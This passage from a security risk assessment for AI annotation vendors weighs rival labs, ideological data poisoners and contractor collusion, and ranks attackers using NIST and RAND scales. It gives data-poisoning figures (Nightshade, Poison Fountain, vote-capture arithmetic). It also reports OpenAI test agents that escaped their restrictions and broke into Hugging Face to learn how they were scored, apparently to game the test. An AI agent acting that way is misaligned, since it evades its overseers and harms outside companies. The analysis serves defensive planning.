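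The legal risk of hiring a spy is much larger than the fee, and the spy may end up as a witness. Deel has spent more than a year and a half in court, and Rippling is suing its chief executive and two other senior figures personally. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department has also opened a criminal investigation, according to CTech's *Justice Department opens criminal investigation into Deel over espionage allegations*, though Deel said it wasn't aware of one.

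### Would a rival falsify training data?

All of these disputes are about taking confidential information. Scale accuses Ling of copying documents, and Rippling accuses O'Brien of passing on what he saw. Apple alleges that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its confidential information when they left for OpenAI (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI has since countersued, also over trade secrets (Hines, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*). None of these companies has accused another of secretly altering its data. As with the attacks on software suppliers, the lack of accusations is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, but a rival also has several reasons not to try it.

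One deterrent to sabotaging a rival lab is that most of the benefit goes to other companies. If five labs compete and one secretly delays another, the three bystanders gain as much as the saboteur and take none of the risk. Suppose a month's delay would shift $400 million of sales to the other four labs in equal shares, so the saboteur would get $100 million. With a 20% chance that the altered data has any effect, the attempt is worth $20 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 5%, and exposure would cost $2 billion in damages and lost customers, the expected cost is $100 million. With these invented numbers, the gain would have to be more than five times as large before the attempt made sense.

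Sharing vendors also gives labs a reason not to sabotage each other. A lab that tampered with a competitor's data at Mercor or Surge would be attacking its own supplier. Reviewers who trained on the altered examples might repeat the mistakes on the saboteur's projects. If the vendor found out, it would probably drop the saboteur as a client, and other vendors might too.

The sabotage would also be hard to keep secret. AI researchers change employers often, and some of the people who knew about it would eventually work for the victim. A state can threaten its agents with prison for talking, but a company can offer little more than money and a confidentiality agreement, and courts don't enforce agreements to hide a crime.

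The argument is weaker in a very close race. Suppose only two labs are still competing, and the one behind believes that delaying its rival by a month would be worth $1 billion. No other lab would share the gain, and the same 20% chance would be worth $200 million, twice the expected cost of exposure. If its leaders thought the race would be over in months, they might also stop worrying about lawsuits that would take years. But they would probably still look first at more certain options, such as hiring away the people who run the rival's training.

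A single employee might also act without the company's approval, hoping to impress a manager or help a project that is falling behind. That person would ignore most of the downsides above, because the company would bear them. But the employee would have no budget for bribes and no accomplices, and would face the same difficulties as any other lone saboteur.

### Ratings

Rival labs have moderate intent to use a stake in a vendor to see or influence other clients' work. They have a clear motive, and Meta has bought a stake in Scale, but it seems to have wanted Wang more than anything in Scale's files. Capability is high, since no one is better able to use a lab's plans than another lab. Opportunity is high at Scale, where Meta's chief AI officer chairs the board. It is moderate at vendors that no lab partly owns, where a competitor would first have to negotiate a stake or hire senior staff.

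Rival labs have low intent to attack a vendor covertly, because they can learn much of what they want by hiring people. Other annotation vendors have moderate intent to steal documents about clients, if Scale's unproven allegations are a fair guide. Both have low intent to falsify data, though a lab's intent could rise if it were losing a race against a single competitor.

Rival labs are highly capable of covert attacks. They know better than most intelligence services how a competitor is likely to filter and use its training data, and some have models that are very good at finding ways into other companies' software. A rival vendor is moderately capable, since it would usually need help from an insider.

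A competitor has a moderate opportunity for a covert attack. It can easily get someone hired as a contractor, but to learn a lab's wider plans or change whole deliveries, it would have to recruit a manager or an engineer. Anyone it approached could report the offer.

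## Ideological groups and protest

Some people who would damage or bias training data on principle want to stop or slow AI, others want to defend creative work and jobs, and others may want a model to favour their politics or religion. Opponents of AI and researchers working with artists have already built tools that corrupt training data, but these tools work through the open web rather than through annotation vendors. A group that wanted to change a model's opinions would have more reason to join a vendor's workforce, though there is no widely known case of a group trying this.

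Few of AI's critics seem interested in data poisoning. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed or discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these involved poisoning, a count that excludes most posts about tools that alter images.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that produces faulty text and code intended to end up in AI training data. Participating website owners set up their sites to recognise AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, and send them the service's output. This output differs with each request, so a lab can't filter it out by matching known copies. Zhang and colleagues date the service's release to December 2025, and it drew press attention in January 2026.

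The project's website cites the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that machine intelligence threatens humanity. It then says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," according to Futurism. An anonymous insider told The Register that nobody could stop the technology because it had already spread worldwide, so only "weapons" were left.

The insider also claimed that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but the insider is unnamed and is the only source for this. Zhang and colleagues describe a service run by a single developer, who also wrote more than half the posts in its Reddit community. People inside the labs would have much better ways to damage training data than a public website. So the claim may be exaggerated, or the members may have wanted a method that was less likely to get them fired.

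The output is convincing, but three researchers who checked 322 samples by hand found at least one error in 68% of them, such as an invented fact, a misused programming tool or broken logic. One sports report mentions a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. The code passed the published filters for StarCoder2, an open code-writing model, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. Those filters check whether code is well formed, but not whether it does what it should. Less of the text passed, between 0.1% and 50.8% depending on the filters.

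There is much less evidence that Poison Fountain's output reaches training sets. In the first half of 2026, the Common Crawl archive stored only 14 pages of it, all from the developer's own site. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor, all teaching the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors differ from page to page, so they reinforce each other less. The labs' own crawlers may have collected far more pages, but AI companies don't publish what they fetch. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output, so its effect on models remains unmeasured.

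Activists have had quicker results with chatbots that search the web. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice president (Dellinger, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, 2026). Members of a Reddit group devoted to misleading AI had been spreading a story that the vice president had died of rabies. What appears to be the same group has 46,000 followers, according to *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026).

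A single person can do this. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the article's title, they almost certainly found the page through web search, because training a model takes much longer.

### Nightshade

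Researchers at the University of Chicago made Nightshade for artists who don't want image generators trained on their work without permission. It can alter a picture of a dog so slightly that people still see a dog, but a model trained on it learns features of something else, such as a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws cats when users ask for dogs.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that about 100 altered images were usually enough to corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading image model. The damage spread to related words, so corrupting "dog" also affected "puppy". When the researchers corrupted 250 concepts with 100 images each, the model also drew worse pictures of things they hadn't targeted.

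Artists would probably need many more images to affect a large model trained from scratch. The researchers updated Stable Diffusion XL with only 100,000 clean images, so 25,000 altered ones would have made up a fifth of the new data. When they trained a smaller model from scratch, the number of altered images needed rose with the number of clean ones, to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. In one common dataset of 600 million images, about 600,000 captions (0.1%) mention dogs. If the 2% figure holds at that scale, corrupting "dog" would take at least 12,000 altered images. Artists could produce that many, but they would have to agree on a target.

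Nightshade can help an artist even if a lab detects it, because a lab that discards the altered pictures is no longer training on them, which is what the artist wanted. Shan and colleagues hoped the tool would make unlicensed copying risky enough that developers would pay for licences instead.

Later countermeasures threaten this benefit by cleaning the pictures. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and removed the alterations, so a lab could train on them. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah et al., 2026) shows that ordinary image models with a simple text prompt can strip the protection from six kinds of protected image. Artists remain keen on protective tools, and the University of Cambridge reports almost nine million downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style.

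An artist would gain little by attacking an annotation vendor, since falsifying judgements wouldn't protect any pictures. Translators and programmers who fear for their jobs have a stronger motive, because vendors hire them to produce data for the AI systems that might replace them. But they can also refuse the work or organise a strike, which would openly pressure the vendor without falsifying anything.

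### Joining the workforce

A political or religious group could have its members apply to a vendor separately, without mentioning their connection. The vendor would struggle to identify these applicants from their online behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that, within the same Reddit community, people who posted about actions against AI were less likely than others to post toxic content.

Getting hired is easier than gaining influence. In an invented project, the vendor gives each comparison to five contractors chosen at random and keeps the majority answer. If a share *s* of contractors belongs to the group and all the others disagree with it, the group wins when at least three of the five are members:

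$$P(\text{group wins}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, s^{k} (1-s)^{5-k}$$

If five randomly chosen contractors vote on each comparison, a group of 50 among 1,000 contractors would hold a majority of the votes about 0.1% of the time. The group does better on questions that already divide people. If the other contractors split evenly, each vote has a 52.5% chance of favouring the group's answer, and the group wins about 55% of the comparisons. It could therefore slightly shift a model's answers to contested moral questions, but it would almost never overturn an answer on which the other contractors clearly agreed.

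Even 50 members is a lot to get onto one project, because the vendor decides who works on what. If it picked the 1,000 contractors at random from a pool of 100,000, the group would need about 5,000 members in the pool to get 50 onto the project. A project that needs a narrow speciality, such as Catholic ethics or Islamic law, is more exposed because the pool is much smaller and many of the applicants may know each other.

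In theory, far fewer people could manipulate some training methods. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single labeller who answers strategically can, in the worst case, ruin the result of one method designed to balance different people's preferences. This is weak evidence of how much one contractor could change a model at a frontier lab, which combines many sources of data.

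### Disagreement and sabotage

A parent asks a chatbot, "My 15-year-old no longer believes in God. Should I still make her come to church?" Answer A suggests that the family keep going together and make room for her doubts. Answer B suggests letting her stay at home and talking about faith in other ways. A devout contractor chooses A and an atheist chooses B. If the lab asked for their personal judgement, both have done what it paid for. The lab can also learn from their disagreement that reasonable people want different answers to this question.

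Suppose instead that the client's instructions say to set personal beliefs aside and choose the answer that gives the parent more options. If forty members of a church privately agree to pick the more religious answer every time, and to give "better organised" as the reason, they are attacking the project, even though every one of them sincerely prefers A. Forty atheists who did the same for B would also be attacking it. The vendor should check whether people are secretly working together against the client's instructions, whatever their opinions.

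Contractors who openly complain together that a guideline is unfair to believers are coordinating, but they aren't saboteurs, because they aren't hiding anything. A contractor who tells her manager she can't in good conscience follow the guideline isn't a saboteur either, and the manager can move her to another project. Someone who acts alone and secretly ignores the instructions does compromise the data, but belongs in the category of independent insiders.

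Disagreement among annotators is too common to be a useful warning sign. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an agreement rate of 63% among Anthropic's annotators, and random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judgements vary with culture, expertise and tiredness, and people may want a cautious answer to a safety question but dislike one in casual conversation. Many judgements aren't settled opinions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent annotators, and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A vendor that dismissed everyone with unusual answers could therefore bias its own data.

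Two devout contractors who have never met may agree on every religious question, so unusually strong agreement doesn't prove a plot. A better check uses questions where the instructions clearly require an answer the suspected group would dislike. Most honest believers will follow the instructions. If a dozen accounts keep getting these questions wrong and explain their choices in nearly the same words, the vendor has good reason to investigate.

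A manager with strong views could tilt the data by choosing which contractors judge which answers, even if every judgement is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, simulated this with 104 people's real ratings of chatbot safety. They used each person's past ratings to assign them answers they were likely to call unsafe, while keeping everyone's workload the same. In one test, the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 15.64% to 72.37%. In another split of the same data, it rose only from 0% to 5.02%, so the method is unreliable. But a vendor that checks only its contractors would miss this manipulation.

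### Publicity and secrecy

Many ideological groups want attention, and a public protest gets it the same day. The organisers don't need access to a vendor, and they can explain their reasons in their own words. However, a protest outside an annotation vendor might draw little coverage, because few people have heard of these companies.

A leak would probably get more attention for less effort. If a contractor gave a newspaper the instructions telling annotators which political answers to mark down, the lab couldn't easily dismiss its own document. Contract workers have already spoken to Business Insider about the personal data they saw on Meta's projects. The leaker might lose their job and face a lawsuit, but wouldn't need accomplices or knowledge of how the lab trains its models.

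A group that secretly alters data gets no attention until it reveals what it did. The lab can then remove the data and retrain, and the group would still struggle to prove that its votes had changed anything. It might do better to pretend that contractors had submitted false votes. If a hacker falsely claimed to have altered the data, the vendor could disprove the claim by comparing the data with a protected copy. That wouldn't work here, because contractors' false votes would be in both. The vendor would have to recheck a sample of the judgements.

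Some writers defend poisoning as a form of protest. In an article that Stuff (2026) republished, three academics at Monash University compare it to strikes and sabotage in past fights for labour rights, and quote the philosopher John Rawls in defence of civil disobedience. But Rawls also required civil disobedience to be public. Poison Fountain, which announces its purpose, comes closer to meeting that requirement than a contractor who secretly falsifies labels. The academics concede that poisoning may hurt users who trust AI too much. That should trouble anyone who opposes AI on safety grounds, since false judgements in medical or safety data would make a model more dangerous.

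Keeping a compromise secret makes sense mainly for a group that cares more about a model's answers to millions of people than about its own publicity. Such a group can also publish its views where web crawlers will find them, as states do with propaganda.

### Ratings

Ideological groups have low intent to alter a vendor's data and moderate intent to leak information. Opponents of AI have a clear motive to alter data and have poisoned it before, but the open web is a better place for them to do so. The motive of a religious or political group is still hypothetical. Intent to alter data could rise if a popular model's answers on abortion or a war became a national dispute, particularly if people learned which vendor had supplied the judgements used to train it.

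Ideological groups have a low ability to change a model. Poison Fountain's developer can write faulty code that passes public filters, but a group inside a vendor would also need many members on the right project. Most volunteers also know little about how a lab uses its data. These groups have a moderate ability to leak information, because each contractor normally sees only one project.

The opportunity for leaking is high, since anyone who passes the entry tests can read a project's instructions. It is moderate for coordinated tampering, because the vendor decides which contractors work together.

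## Ranking the candidates for a particular vendor

The attackers considered so far are all people or organisations. In July 2026, AI agents that break into companies without being told to also became candidates. A vendor should add them to the list before ranking it.

### AI agents that nobody directed

That month, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agents (copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own) were not supposed to contact each other or use the internet. Some got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported that these agents did it to cheat on the test.

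Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, since they could already produce the required answers. They believed the program would also check how they had got those answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

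Impossible exercises appear to have been a major cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the exercises (22%), but 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

An annotation vendor writes and holds scoring scripts and rubrics, the kind of material these agents were looking for. An agent stuck on a vendor's faulty task might search the vendor's servers for the script that grades the task. Nobody has reported this happening. A vendor can make it less likely by confirming before delivery that every task has a solution, which its clients would want anyway.

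There may have been many smaller incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegation, and an agent can escape control in a test without reaching another company.

On the same scale as the other candidates, undirected agents have moderate intent, to the extent that software pursuing a score can have intent. They have a clear motive and have attacked a different kind of supplier before. Their capability is high because they found and used previously unknown flaws. Their opportunity is moderate if a vendor's practice tasks can connect to the vendor's servers, and low if the lab runs the tasks on well-isolated machines. If a criminal or a state directs the agents, the attack counts under that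 criminal or state.

### Placing the candidates on two published scales

An actor needs all three of intent, capability and opportunity, so the quickest way to rank candidates is by their lowest rating. Criminals, rival labs, lone insiders and ideological groups each have at least one low rating for falsifying labels, so they rank near the bottom for that attack. But at least six candidates tie at moderate, including extortion gangs and states that want to plant a backdoor.

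The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards agency, rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, each from very low to very high. The targeting and intent scales help to separate the candidates. Targeting measures how closely the adversary has singled out its victim, from accepting any victim to studying particular employees and suppliers. Intent combines how much harm the adversary wants to do with how carefully it hides. It is low for an adversary that grabs sensitive information without caring who notices, and high for one that wants to undermine a critical part of the victim's work and takes great care to stay hidden.

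*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research institute RAND, rates operations instead of actors. It defines five levels of "operational capacity" by what an attacker can put into one operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers taking easy opportunities |
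| 3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100, with a state's help | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence services |
| 5 | 1,000, with a state's help | Years | $1 billion | The few operations those services care about most |

Neither NIST nor RAND has rated these candidates as threats to an annotation vendor, so the placements below are judgements.

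| Candidate | NIST capability | NIST intent | NIST targeting | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion gangs | Moderate | Low | Low | 2, sometimes 3 |
| States copying models | Very high | Moderate | High | 4 |
| States planting a backdoor | Very high | High | Very high | 4, or 5 for a top priority |
| Independent insiders | Low | Low | Low | 3 |
| Rival labs acting covertly | High | Moderate | High | 3 |
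| Ideological groups | Low | Low | Low | 1 or 2 |
| Undirected AI agents | High | Low | Low | 3 |

Extortion gangs get a low rating for intent here because they advertise what they steal, but they are the outsiders most likely to attempt an attack. Ranking likely attackers by NIST's intent ratings would therefore put the gangs near the bottom, below states that may never make an attempt.

RAND's levels need similar care. RAND put insiders at level 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. But its example of an insider is a senior member of a lab's research team, who has much more access than an ordinary contractor. RAND also left data poisoning out of its study, so level 4 indicates how well a state could get into a vendor, but not whether the data it altered would survive a lab's training.

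A vendor can't dismiss an attacker for being at a low level either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the theft of know-how, some of which a thief can pick up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Much of what a vendor holds can be picked up the same way. The experts RAND consulted for the study thought even level 1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They also considered human sources, including staff who talk too freely, a serious risk at every level.

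The number of potential attackers also matters. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND points out that the chance of a breach rises with the number of attempts. If ten amateurs each have an independent 10% chance of getting in, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

### A vendor with three labs and 20,000 contractors

To get from these scales to a ranking, a vendor also needs to know how often each attack is likely and what it would cost. NIST recommends first stating what decision the assessment should support. Suppose an invented vendor has three frontier labs as clients and 20,000 contractors, and wants to know which attack to spend its next security budget on. For each one, it estimates

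$$\text{expected yearly loss} = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success if attempted}) \times \text{loss}$$

| Attack | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance of success | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by criminals | 0.30 | 0.30 | $50 million | $4.5 million | 61% |
| Bribed insider | 0.50 | 0.40 | $10 million | $2 million | 89% |
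| Covert alteration by a state | 0.01 | 0.20 | $2 billion | $4 million | 2% |

All the inputs are illustrative. Extortion ranks first, but only narrowly. If the chance that a state makes an attempt is 2% instead of 1%, the state ranks first at $8 million. If the chance is 0.5%, the state falls to $2 million, level with the bribed insider. The state overtakes extortion once the chance passes 1.125%, and nobody can estimate it precisely enough to distinguish that from 1%. The vendor can reasonably conclude that extortion and a state attack both deserve more attention than bribery, but it has no basis for ranking one of them above the other.

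The ranking also depends on whose losses count. A lab would bear most of the $2 billion, because it would have to withdraw and retrain a model that its customers were already using. If the vendor could lose at most $200 million before going bankrupt, its own expected loss from the state is only $400,000 a year, and the state ranks last. The vendor and the lab could therefore agree on every probability and still want to spend money on different precautions. A lab that worries about backdoors should write the precautions it wants into the contract, and probably pay for them.

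Each of the three estimates would change for different reasons. The chance of attempted extortion jumps when criminals compromise a tool the vendor uses, as happened before the Mercor breach. The loss is smaller if the labs keep their projects on their own platforms.

The estimate for bribery depends on how many people have something to sell. A 50% chance of an attempt means each of the 20,000 contractors has roughly a 1 in 29,000 chance of getting an offer in a given year. At that rate, doubling the workforce would raise the chance of an attempt to 75%. Smaller project teams would reduce what a bribed contractor could deliver.

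A state is more likely to try to compromise the vendor if one of the three labs takes a clear lead over its competitors or starts working for a military. Its chance of success rises if the vendor supplies a lab with both example answers and comparisons. The damage depends mostly on what people use the model for by the time somebody finds the backdoor.

The three rows list attacks, and a ranking of attackers would look different. If criminals pay the bribes, they account for $6.5 million a year through extortion and bribery combined, compared with $4 million for the state. The extortion row must then leave out any theft that began with a bribe, to avoid counting it twice.

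A vendor can often compare precautions instead of settling the order of the candidates. Suppose that letting contractors and staff open only the files they need would halve a bribed insider's chance of success, saving $1 million a year; cut the loss from extortion by a fifth, saving $900,000; and cut the state's chance of success by a quarter, saving $1 million. The total would be $2.9 million a year, whereas ending bribery completely would save only $2 million. The real saving would be smaller because attackers adapt to defences, which NIST calls "threat shifting".

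### What the lack of known poisoning cases shows

The least certain input in the example is the 0.01 yearly chance that a state tries to alter the vendor's data. No such case has become public, but whether that justifies a lower figure depends on how likely anyone would be to discover one.

Suppose states had altered vendors' data five times, and each case had an independent chance *d* of becoming known. The chance of seeing none of them is

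$$P(\text{none known}) = (1-d)^5$$

If *d* is 10%, there is about a 59% chance that none of five cases would be public. If *d* is 50%, that chance is about 3%, so the lack of public cases would be strong evidence against five. Someone who initially thought five cases and no cases equally likely should now put the chance of five at about 37% if *d* is 10%, and 3% if *d* is 50%.

The lower figure for *d* is more plausible. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but it is consistent with some known intruders having gone undetected for years. Altered labels also leave fewer traces than a break-in, and a vendor that discovered them might tell only its client.

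The five cases might not be independent, either. If one intelligence service used the same method each time, investigators who found one case would probably find the others. At the extreme, if all five come to light together or not at all, the chance of seeing none is 90% when *d* is 10%, and still 50% when *d* is 50%.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against widespread tampering than against occasional tampering. If there had been 50 independent cases, each with a 10% chance of discovery, the chance that none would be discovered is about 0.5%. A vendor can therefore doubt that states routinely alter training data while accepting that it may have happened a few times.

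None of this helps much with the choice between 0.01 and 0.02, which decides whether the state comes first in the example. If ten large vendors each had a 1% yearly chance of being targeted by a state, there would be a 67% chance of no attempts in four years. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. Even if investigators discovered every attempt, finding none would only slightly favour the lower figure.

A vendor can at least measure its own chance of noticing tampering. It could secretly alter 200 records, send them through its ordinary checks and count how many its reviewers report, then remove the rest before delivery. If the reviewers catch only 10, a year without alarms is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data. The test should include some records that share an odd phrase, because the records in a real backdoor attack probably would.

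### Common errors

Some assessments consider only hackers, so every attacker they list would have to break in and every precaution they propose is software. NIST also includes competitors, suppliers, partners, customers and several types of insider among possible adversaries. A vendor that left these out would have no reason to reassess its risks when an AI lab that competes with its customers bought a stake in it, as Meta did with Scale.

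Assessors also tend to believe whoever claims responsibility for an attack. A gang may claim someone else's work to attract buyers, and a state may pose as a gang, as the GRU did with NotPetya. The warning sign is that every account of who did it traces back to the claimant's announcement.

A victim's early guesses can also be wrong. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an AI system and said the company didn't know which model was behind it. It suggested either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely available model without any. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible came from its own tests. Anyone who had already listed the attack as the work of criminals would have had to correct the list. It helps to record each attribution with its date, its source and the source's confidence.

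Treating nationality as evidence is unfair and ineffective. An investigator can check for this error by changing the nationality in a contractor's file, keeping the behaviour the same, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Suppose 1,000 of the invented vendor's 20,000 contractors are citizens of a hostile state, and two of them work for its intelligence service. Suspecting all 1,000 would be wrong about 998 of them. It would also miss the North Korean workers who apply under stolen American identities. Several accounts that share one bank account, or a contractor who opens files from projects they don't work on, are much better reasons to investigate. A government's legal power over people inside its borders is also worth considering, but it depends on where someone works and applies to everyone there, whatever their nationality.

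If a table of risks double-counts an insider and their sponsor, one incident will support two rows. This mistake is easy to make with NIST's guide, which lists insiders as adversaries and separately lists planting people in an organisation as an attack by outside adversaries.

### When to rank again

NIST advises organisations to keep monitoring the factors behind an assessment and to decide in advance what should trigger an update. After a small change, they need to redo only the parts it affects. For an annotation vendor, four kinds of change should trigger a review of the ranking.

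A new owner can change a rival's opportunity from moderate to high in a day, even if the vendor's security stays the same. The vendor should also look at the owner's other investments, because a fund may hold shares in a competing lab.

A new client can raise the loss from a single theft. If the invented vendor took on a fourth lab of the same size and stored its files alongside the others, the loss from extortion might rise from $50 million to nearly $70 million. A client that does military work would also make the vendor more interesting to foreign states. Losing a client can also add risk, since the vendor may dismiss hundreds of people who know its systems well.

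A new subcontractor brings in workers and computers that the vendor hasn't checked. The ranking should count its staff among the people who could take a bribe and its owners among those who could influence the vendor. If the subcontractor hires subcontractors of its own, the vendor should find out who they are before sending them a client's instructions.

A breach is a reason to redo the ranking even if it happened at another company, because thieves sell passwords and may use them months later. Suppose a supplier of the invented vendor loses a set of access keys, and this raises the chance that an extortion attempt succeeds from 0.30 to 0.60. The expected yearly loss from extortion rises to $9 million, which is more than the higher estimate for the state, $8 million. Extortion should stay ahead of the state in the ranking until the vendor has replaced every key the thieves might hold.
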